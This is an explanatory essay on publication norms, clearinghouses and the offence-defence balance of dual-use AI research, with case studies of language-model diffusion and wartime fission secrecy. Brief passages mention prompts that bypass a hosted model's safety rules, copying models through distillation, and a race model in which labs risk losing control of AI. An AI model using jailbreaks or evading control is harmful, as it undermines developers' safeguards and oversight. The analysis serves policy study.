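# Publication norms and clearinghouses for dual-use AI research, and their effect on how results spread

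## What do publication norms and clearinghouses do to the spread of a technology?

Publication norms are shared expectations, written or unwritten, about what researchers release, to whom and when. Scientists follow them mostly because reviewers, colleagues and employers expect them to. A clearinghouse is a central body that collects technical information from many sources and passes it on, either to everyone or to selected recipients. Both matter most in fields that produce dual-use results, which are findings, methods or models that can serve protective or civilian purposes but can also cause harm. Nuclear physicists, virologists and computer security researchers have all argued about how openly to share such results, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers began debating this in earnest in 2019.

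Grover, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text how to write more of it) from the University of Washington, is a clear example of a dual-use result in AI. Its makers designed it to write fake news, because they wanted to understand the threat and help others build tools against it (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). They published the code, which anyone could also use to flood a website with false articles.

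Diffusion is the spread of the ability to make or use a technology from its first holder to others. These two abilities can spread at very different speeds. In 2022, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined nine models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. It estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could by then run such a model on their own set-up. But it also concluded, with 85% confidence, that nobody had publicly built one without a machine learning company with more than $10 million in funding.

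The publication norm in AI has long leaned towards openness. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It describes a field in which researchers publish papers at conferences and then put their code, their trained models and often their data online for anyone to download. In 2021 NeurIPS, the most prestigious of these conferences, told authors that including the code behind a main result was best practice. Some researchers depart from the norm and still publish. Google, for instance, has kept a large set of labelled images to itself. Shevlane found that this arrangement assigned no role to risks to society.

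Controlled publication means releasing a result in part, late, or only to approved readers, as OpenAI did in February 2019 when it released a small version of its GPT-2 model and held back the larger ones. Publicising a result means going beyond making it available and drawing attention to it through announcements, indexes, summaries or translations. For example, an AI researcher might post on Twitter about a paper that is already online. The post adds no technical information, but it leads more people to read the paper.

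Shevlane calls publication norms and clearinghouses "knowledge-control regimes", the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's term for arrangements that allocate rights and burdens over knowledge. Such regimes can restrict the flow of knowledge, as military classification does, or widen it, as the Creative Commons licence does, so the practical choice is usually between different kinds of control.

### What a developer can release

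"Publishing" an AI system can mean several things, which a developer can do separately, and each helps a different sort of follower. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to have found it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer releases.

The list below orders releases roughly from most abstract to most usable. The figures come from Rethink Priorities and are for GPT-3-generation models.

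- The fact that something works tells a follower where to put money and people. For a well-equipped rival this can be the only missing piece. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a GPT-3-like model; what they seem to have lacked was the conviction that one would be so useful. One of Shevlane's interviewees compared GPT-3 to the atomic bomb, whose only secret was that it could be done.
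- The idea, meaning the method or insight behind the result, spares a follower the search for it. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. That one insight cut the computing cost of matching GPT-3 roughly threefold.
- Training details include the design of the network and its hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training begins. They save failed trial runs. Full disclosure of the hyperparameters saves a follower about 8% of the total computing cost, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%.
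- Code saves engineering time, and it saves small groups the most. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI, an independent research collective, by about two months, and Meta's much larger laboratory by about two weeks.
- Data saves the work of collecting and cleaning text. For EleutherAI the lack of a ready dataset, and of code to process one, cost around four weeks.
- Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. They save the whole cost of training, which for GPT-3 came to something like $49 million in computing once trial and error is counted. With BLOOM, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), a user could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 of computing. The user would first need a very able graduate and some three months of effort.
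- Use through an interface saves both the training and the set-up. The same 150 million words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's interface and took almost no skill. The developer keeps the model.

These are one researcher's best guesses, made in 2022 from a handful of cases, and many of the ranges span an order of magnitude. The prices are long out of date. The ordering is more reliable, and it fits what Shevlane and Dafoe argued on general grounds: a strong insight helps the most capable followers, code helps the less capable, and weights help those who cannot pay for training. A laboratory that publishes its paper but withholds its weights therefore keeps the model from small actors while giving its best-equipped rivals most of what they need.

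Shevlane explains the difference between releasing weights and offering an interface by saying that a downloaded model behaves like information and a hosted model like a tool. Once strangers have copied the weights, nobody can recall them. A company that hosts the model can monitor how customers use it, allow some applications and forbid others, and close accounts. It cannot control the use of ideas in the accompanying paper. An interface also does not fully prevent copying, because a developer can use distillation to train a smaller "student" model from a large "teacher" model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the loss of performance as minimal. A follower who can query a model often enough may therefore reproduce much of what it can do.

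### How a capability reaches others

Open publication is the most direct way for a technology to spread, since its holder makes it available to others. Replication takes more work because a follower has to train a new model from scratch on the same design. Rethink Priorities counts a replication as successful only if the copy performs within 2% of the original on the same tests. In incremental research, the follower slightly changes an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. Until May 2022, this was the usual way to obtain the weights of a GPT-3-like model, because researchers get more credit for an improvement than for a copy.

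Withholding a paper closes the first of these routes for that paper and makes replication harder. It has much less effect on incremental research, which draws on everything else in circulation, including datasets, smaller models, software tools and notes on method. Rethink Priorities calls the result a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of supporting material leads to the spread of the model itself. One laboratory cannot stop a cascade by withholding its own work, which is a reason to think about norms instead of single decisions. Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing, and each of them may be right. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers set that argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

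Results also spread by routes that do not depend on the paper. Independent discovery, in which someone reaches the same result without having seen the first finder's work, limits how long secrecy can delay that spread. Rethink Priorities guessed that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research on scale that led to it, another developer would have reached the same result in about six months, with a range of one to eighteen months. Staff also carry knowledge from one employer to the next. Several of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, taking with them knowledge that no publication policy could have removed.

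Leaks and theft can also spread a technology. Rethink Priorities left both out of its 2022 case studies because neither seemed to have mattered so far, but that soon changed. In early 2023, Meta was sharing its LLaMA model only with approved researchers when someone with authorised access posted the weights on a public internet forum, according to a lesson on model theft by the software security company Snyk. Controlled publication of weights therefore depends on everyone who receives them keeping them private, which is a much heavier demand than a paywalled paper makes of its readers.

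### What holds followers back when everything is public

A follower can have the paper, the code and the data and still fail to reproduce the result, partly because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Training a large model means spreading the work over many processors, noticing when a run is going wrong and working out why. Rethink Priorities estimated that the core team behind a GPT-3-like model needed at least two years of combined experience with models of that scale.

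Computing power was the larger obstacle. On the same estimates, the average project spent about sixteen times as much on computing as on salaries (range 3 to 81). Money and skill can partly substitute for each other. A group with about $2 million for computing would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. A group with about $10 million could have afforded wasted runs and less efficient training, and could have managed with around four people who had two years of relevant experience between them.

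Such barriers weaken over time. Meta built OPT-175B to reproduce GPT-3 and finished two years after OpenAI had published. Its final training run cost an estimated $1.7 million, against $12 million for the original, partly because chips had improved. Other groups had also released software and insights that made the work easier. Keeping the weights private does much to limit diffusion while training is very expensive, because few outsiders can afford to train their own model. As training gets cheaper, protecting ideas and securing the laboratory matter more, and Rethink Priorities expected limits on diffusion to become harder to maintain.

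### Two kinds of clearinghouse

The word "clearinghouse" covers two kinds of institution with nearly opposite purposes. One kind, such as a government technical information service, collects and indexes research reports and distributes them as widely as it can to speed diffusion. It affects whether the people who could use a report find and understand it, which publication leaves to chance. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this receptiveness as one of the factors that determine a publication's effects, and they say it depends on the channel and the presentation as well as on the reader. An engineer at a small firm who would never search an archive may well read a two-page summary that arrives in the post.

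A clearinghouse takes in findings too sensitive to publish widely and passes them to selected recipients, usually the people who can fix the weakness. Computer security has had such bodies for decades. After a student's worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, Shevlane notes, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a centre to coordinate the defence against computer viruses. In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse can influence who learns of a finding first, but it cannot control findings that nobody submits or prevent a stranger from discovering the same flaw independently. Its store of unrepaired weaknesses is also worth stealing.

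A clearinghouse can perform both functions in turn. It may withhold a finding until a fix exists and then publish it to everyone, which delays its spread to one group and speeds its spread to another.

### Three questions about cause and effect

To tell whether controlled publication slows diffusion, researchers have to compare the date when followers caught up with the date when they would have caught up if the first holder had published in full. The second date can't be observed, so they have to estimate it from rivals' projects already under way or from the pace of earlier work. Such estimates are imprecise, as the one-to-eighteen-month range for GPT-3 illustrates.

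A clearinghouse can redirect how a finding spreads even if the total spread hardly changes. Whether it does depends on who receives the finding first and whether they do anything useful with it before others have it too.

Publicising a result may speed its spread. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools. This ranking is an informed judgement about a few cases in which results were publicised and became available at the same time. Separating the two effects would require comparing results that were equally easy to obtain but received different amounts of publicity.

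## When does publishing a dual-use result help attackers more than defenders?

A result that spreads fast may still do little harm, because the people who guard against misuse can read it too. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe tried to work out which side gains more from a publication. They took the idea of the offence-defence balance from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend with a given weapon, and applied it to a piece of knowledge. They considered only deliberate misuse and protection against it, leaving out economic growth, scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories. A publication that makes people less safe by this measure could still do more good than harm overall.

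### What attackers gain

A paper gives attackers nothing new if they would have had the result anyway, as the "Goldilocks zone" implies. They might discover it themselves or get it from another attacker, so if attackers share freely, only one of them needs to be able to discover it. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps nearly everyone who is able to apply it. Publishing ready-made code for exploiting a software flaw even helps people who could never have written it, because the code takes so little skill to use.

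Papers differ in how much else an attacker needs to use them, from nothing to a large investment in equipment and know-how. Research meant for defenders can also help attackers, who can learn how to get past a detector by reading how it works.

### What defenders gain

Like attackers, defenders gain from a publication only if they lacked the knowledge and can apply it. It can give them a new insight or warn them of a danger. A warning helps most when a system has many weaknesses that are hard to find. If a technology has only one obvious misuse, defenders probably know about it already.

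A remedy then has to be possible, someone has to work on it, and it has to reach the people at risk. There may be no remedy if the weakness is part of how the system works, or if the attack is strong enough to overwhelm any defence. Even good remedies can spread slowly. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing its code once, but a weakness in door locks lasts until each building's owner pays for new ones.

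Nearly all of these points favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think there is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

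Defenders in other fields benefit less from publication. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to derive a building's master key from the key to a single door. He knew of no simple, fully effective countermeasure except giving up the master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing a weakness was normal in his own field. Research on how to make a virus helps defenders little if nobody can make a vaccine against it, as with HIV. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. If researchers had published methods of uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better at destroying each other's cities but hardly any better at protecting their own, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons can deter an attack.

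### Which AI results can be patched?

AI researchers took much of their language about publication from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, who replicated GPT-2 with a fellow student at Brown University, objected that delays in publishing software flaws often last only about a month, while OpenAI's delay lasted several months. Another critic, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against their misuse.

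Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides borrowed too much from computer security. AI systems do things that normally require a person, so their misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In a 2019 case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can remove. Some researchers proposed warning the public that text and speech may be fake, but people who heed the warning may also stop believing what is true.

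Their argument works better for some AI results than for others. If someone finds a prompt that bypasses a hosted model's safety rules, the company can change the model or its filters for every customer at once, much like a software patch, although variants of the prompt may still work. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. The person who needs to install an ordinary software patch is usually the one at risk, but the person running an open-weight model may be the attacker, who would rather keep the old version.

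AI tools that find software flaws are a mixed case because programmers can patch each flaw but not the method of finding them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that attackers and defenders have unequal resources, so even a small improvement with no scientific novelty becomes alarming if it makes attacks cheaper or lets attackers overwhelm defenders. A tool that finds thousands of flaws could cause harm just by creating more work than maintainers can handle.

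Voice fraud has partial remedies. A firm can require staff to call back on a known number before they send money, but every firm has to adopt the rule separately, and families are unlikely to adopt it. Software that recognises artificial speech could also help, but a telephone company using it against fraud might have to monitor calls, pay for a great deal of computing and accept that the software would sometimes flag real people.

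Another weakness of detection is that an attacker with a copy of the detector could use it to select articles that pass, which is a reason not to give it to everyone. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" tested this kind of filtering on articles generated by its Grover model. The articles that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples.

AI results that help with biological design look even less like software flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report treats how to steer the balance towards defence as an open question.

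Supporters of openness also assume that publishing an attack leads other researchers to work on defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) compares the numbers of attack and defence papers on AI security. Security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, while AI venues published 332 and 297. Defence papers outnumbered attack papers at some leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS. Researchers do work on defences, then, but less so in security, the field whose disclosure habits AI borrowed. The counts do not show whether attack papers prompted the defence work, and one good defence may counter many attacks.

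Some defenders would also have had the knowledge without the paper. Facebook employs many AI researchers and could probably work out how an attack on its platform might work, so it may learn little from a publication. A small bank or a local newspaper would probably learn more. Attackers also vary in what they can do without help. A government running a disinformation campaign may be able to rebuild a model from scratch, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by what the most capable attacker could do.

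They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples and did not measure outcomes. Their case is strongest where misuse exploits something that many people would have to change separately, and weakest where a single owner can update the system.

They also advise researchers to judge a line of research as a whole, since a model's weaknesses may not last. One objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was that users could not easily steer what it wrote, which made it a poor tool for propaganda. Within months, Grover and a model from Salesforce had begun to solve that problem.

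### An illustration in months

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the time a fix takes. Someone makes a dual-use discovery at month 0, and we follow events for 36 months. A month counts as exposed if attackers can use the result and defenders have no fix in place. Attackers discover the result themselves at month 12, or get it at month 2 if the finder publishes. Under full secrecy, defenders learn of it only from the first attack, also at month 12.

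The exposure is the number of months from when attackers arrive until the fix is ready or month 36, whichever comes first. If the fix is ready before they arrive, the exposure is zero.

| What the finder does | Attackers arrive | Defenders start work | Exposed months if a fix takes 1 month | Exposed months if a fix takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the result secret | Month 12 | Month 12 | 1 | 24 |
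| Publishes it | Month 2 | Month 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Tells only defenders | Month 12 | Month 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Tells only defenders, but it leaks at month 2 | Month 2 | Month 0 | 0 | 22 |

If a fix takes one month, the choice between publication, private notice and secrecy makes little difference. If it takes 24 months, telling defenders privately halves the exposure compared with secrecy, but if the result leaks at month 2, private notice is no better than publication. Private notice is therefore worthwhile only as long as defenders can keep the result secret.

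Even with the slow fix, publication also does slightly better than secrecy, because secrecy leaves defenders idle for a year. It does worse than secrecy when the fix takes longer than 26 months. With no fix, publication leaves defenders exposed for 34 months, compared with 24 under secrecy or private notice. Nuclear engineers in the 1960s had no fix either, and could only choose how soon others would have the weapon.

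The count treats every exposed month as equally bad. But publication may give the result to thousands of people when only one group would have found it unaided, and a month with thousands of attackers is worse than a month with one. The example also assumes that defenders use their head start, which only measurement can confirm.

### Bostrom's information hazards

So far an attacker has either had a result or lacked it, but a publication can also do harm by drawing attention to something already public. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, describes several ways in which this and other harms can happen. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spread, when the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes six hazards by the form in which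 the information travels:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. A capable developer may be able to work out the rest.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even one that is already public.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others copy, such as a bad role model.
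- A signalling hazard comes from what an act of communication reveals about the person behind it. Serious academics may avoid a topic popular with cranks, for instance, and leave important work undone.
- An evocation hazard comes from the manner of presentation, since a vivid account of an event can stir reactions that a dry one does not.

Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect. Some strengthen an enemy or a competitor. Others disturb markets and social norms, lead people into error, spoil something they value (as when someone gives away the end of a film) or disrupt computer systems. The last group comes from technological progress itself, regardless of who holds the technology.

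Attention hazards are the most relevant to publicising a result. An attacker has many possible methods and does not know which will work best. Defenders who publish a careful ranking of their own worst weaknesses do much of that searching for him. The fact that a danger is "already out there" is therefore not enough to justify publicising it. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, a memoir Bostrom considers rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

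A discovery can also be hazardous before anyone publishes it. Bostrom imagines a country with a large military lead that can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons. If it develops new generations faster, its rivals also advance faster and its lead does not grow. Such a country may be safer if it does less research, and people who debate only publication would miss that option.

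None of this is a general case for secrecy. Bostrom catalogues harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to ignore the hazard. He notes that policies restricting information have often served insiders' special interests. He also observes that the strongest argument for uncompromising openness may itself rest on an information hazard, because scholars who make convenient exceptions to truthful reporting may weaken a valuable and fragile norm.

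### What researchers disagree about

People who accept all of these points can still disagree about a particular release. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) trace much of this disagreement to different beliefs about three things.

People disagree about the risks of publishing and restricting AI research. Openness can help malicious users, but restriction can leave control of AI with a few rich laboratories and countries. People also disagree about whether restriction works. Sceptics expect another group to release the same thing soon, while supporters hope that even a short delay will give defenders time to prepare. Finally, they disagree about how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Those who expect them soon have reason to practise careful release now, even if today's models do not need it.

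Evidence could settle part of the dispute over delaying publication. Researchers can check how long a delay lasted and how defenders used the time, although they cannot check a forecast of future danger in the same way. Evidence about delays will also not persuade people who value openness for its own sake.

Whittlestone and Ovadya note that laboratories already hold back some work for practical or commercial reasons and could use the danger of misuse as an excuse to hold back more. They suggest that established procedures and institutions should govern such decisions, as they do in biology and computer security.

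They also suggest assessing risks before a project begins, much as review boards assess medical research on human subjects. This would leave less to decide at publication, since researchers could avoid or monitor dangerous work from the start. But much AI research aims at general abilities, whose uses are hard to predict.

### How openness affects the race between developers

Publication also affects how fast developers race each other, which can be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers the effects of promptly releasing code, algorithms and scientific insights. He expects this openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development and is more concerned that it would narrow the gap between competitors.

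If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose an advanced system takes another six months to make safe after it is finished. A developer with a long lead could stop and do that work, but one with rivals close behind would lose its lead by doing so. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom expects that if there are enough competitors, at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

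Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. It also lets outsiders examine a system, which matters because developers can more easily deceive themselves about its safety than about its abilities.

Bostrom's answer depends on the kind of information. He favours sharing safety techniques, as long as they do not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may intensify the AI race. Sharing code and science adds little risk while advanced AI is far off, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it arrives, but sharing becomes riskier as advanced AI gets closer. A developer could start open and close later, so early openness does not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

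An economic model gives the opposite result for one extreme case. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) considers three equal laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory devotes a constant share of its computing power to making AI more capable and 5% to safety. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI at any laboratory destroys the prospects of all three. Safety knowledge grows with time, so slower development leaves the laboratories better prepared at each stage.

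To decide whether to slow down, a laboratory compares the hazard it would avoid with what a month's delay would cost it. Gan measures the benefit, V, as the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay across the industry. Under a common rule set for their joint benefit, the laboratories accept the delay if

V ≥ r

where r is the rate at which they discount the future, 0.25% a month. Laboratories that race each other accept it only if

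V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, κ (0.075) measures how strongly a month's lead affects the odds of winning, and π (0.5) is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The term Nr appears because each of the three laboratories takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The rest of the formula is the reward for getting ahead of rivals. The threshold is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

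Now suppose every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately. All three then work from the same frontier, so extra research by one also advances the others, and no laboratory can gain a lead or the reward for having one. Each laboratory's research also changes the shared hazard and the common arrival date in the same proportion. Each laboratory therefore weighs the full hazard against its own impatience, and the threshold falls back to r.

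Gan calculates that racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they coordinate their pace or share fully, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%. If they stay on separate frontiers but have no reward for speed, they take 55 months and the chance is 12%.

Bostrom and Gan differ mainly over whether a developer can still get ahead. In Bostrom's scenario, developers share their algorithms but can still get ahead if they have more computing power or data. In Gan's ideal case, any progress a laboratory makes immediately belongs to everyone. Partial openness could therefore make the race closer, while complete openness would end it.

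Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of the ideal. Laboratories delay publication and keep their lead in the meantime. They also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model does not include.

The figures describe a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose several other inputs by assumption. At the calculated pace, coordinating laboratories would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, compared with 50% in the race, which is a reason not to take the dates literally. Gan also notes that, in the scenario, laboratories cannot change their research share along the way and earn nothing from customers during the race, computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever they do, and safety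 learning does not speed up as total computing power grows.

Gan's model includes only the hazard from the laboratories' own systems, not the harm outsiders could cause using published findings. Perfect sharing would end the race in the model but could therefore still fail Shevlane and Dafoe's test.

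## Did withholding results slow their spread in the Second World War?

Some physicists realised that fission, the newly discovered splitting of uranium atoms, might lead to a bomb, so in 1939 they tried to agree on a publication policy for their whole field, as Shevlane and Dafoe would later recommend. Their first attempt failed within weeks, but a second, in 1940, lasted until official secrecy took over. In the same years the US Patent Office issued thousands of secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose their patent applications. The orders left enough records for an economist to measure some of their effects.

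### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking since 1933 about chain reactions, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up more atoms. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. They also found secrecy alien to science. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart pieced the story together from letters and interviews.

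News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later said that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration* he remembered telling Joliot that physicists in England, France and America should discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. By Weart's account the letter was more tentative, and Szilard wrote that he might send a cable some weeks later and wanted to explain in advance what it would be about. Fermi also wrote to Joliot that week but did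 not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's collaborators, recalled that "we simply published."

Their note appeared in *Nature* in March 1939 and reported that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When the French note came out, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also expected Joliot to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their results, since they would still be able to read the French ones.

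At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan but doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts. A group in Washington that had observed a related effect agreed to hold back its future papers.

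Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group could hardly imagine everyone keeping to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia circle. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money for industrial nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. The secret also seemed to be leaking anyway, because an American news service had wrongly announced that the Washington group had already made the French group's discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, attributes the refusal to a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans joined the agreement.

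The Columbia group then published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate of the number of neutrons, and many physicists began to take chain reactions seriously. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two others wrote independently to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. The separate German letters support this conclusion, although fission had been public for months and somebody would probably have written to a ministry before long.

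### How physicists came to screen their own papers

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939. In the United States, which was still neutral, physicists kept publishing. The government had set up a committee on uranium but left secrecy to the physicists. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves.

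Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on nuclear reactors and asked the editor to delay printing it. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also saw that withholding results hurt young physicists more than famous ones, and proposed a fund to add to their salaries. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper on how a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying more official backing than he had, and Turner asked the journal to delay publishing his.

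This method could not reach physicists whom Szilard did not know about. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step in the process Turner had described. Weart says they had failed to see the connection with fission. Protests from scientists, including some from Britain, helped to settle the argument in favour of secrecy.

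By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found an institution that could reach everyone, the National Academy of Sciences, which he had recently joined. In an American Institute of Physics interview (*Gregory Breit*, 1975), he described urging the Academy to keep track of the fission problem through a publications committee. Smyth dates the proposal to a meeting in April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The Academy's research council appointed a committee, often called the Reference Committee, and Breit took charge of its work on uranium. He immediately wrote to journal editors proposing a voluntary procedure.

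An editor who received a paper related to fission would send it to Breit's committee before printing it. The committee circulated it by mail for comment among physicists who knew the field. It released the papers it thought harmless and withheld the others from all but a limited number of researchers. To protect the authors' priority, Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, each with its original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

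Within a few weeks, and without government involvement, the procedure covered American fission research. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, but they were now "essentially on a war basis". A 1946 statement quoted in APS News (2024) called for the release of withheld research and said the army wished to loosen its secrecy rules where national security allowed.

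Physicists accepted in 1940 what they had refused in 1939 largely because of the war, since France was falling as Breit wrote his letters. The 1940 plan was also easier to carry out, because it needed the agreement of editors in one country instead of laboratories in four, and nearly all important American physics papers went through the office of John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*. It also came from the National Academy, and Weart thinks the French might have taken the 1939 plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

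*The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*, describes how self-censorship rapidly gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, which strictly limited what each worker could know.

### What the silence kept from Germany

Rivals worked out some of the withheld results themselves. Between June 1939 and February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all concluded that a reactor should be possible if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. Withholding could do more to slow the spread of a result that only one group had.

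The best example is a measurement that Fermi and Anderson made in the spring of 1940, which indicated that carbon would be suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually asked him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists tested carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it would not work. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

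That depends on whether the Germans would have trusted an American figure over their own, and on how much a working reactor would have helped them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises its case study of Szilard, judges that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. It adds that this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes some of these reasons in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he would need to build a bomb, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The whole German project employed perhaps 1,000 people. Shapin, in another review of *Restricted Data*, notes that many scientists on both sides thought a bomb impossible,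 or too expensive to attempt during the war.

Withholding results also misled an ally. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to deuterium, and the British followed them and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

### What Soviet physicists inferred, and what spies brought them

Soviet physicists had learned a great deal from foreign journals. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) cited numerous recent papers, most of them published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Holloway describes how Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, wondered whether to publish a paper on how to calculate the amount of material a chain reaction needs, and then did so. He and a colleague later used the method in a secret memorandum for the British government. Two Soviet physicists made a similar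 calculation using the published paper, so keeping the memorandum's conclusion secret did little good.

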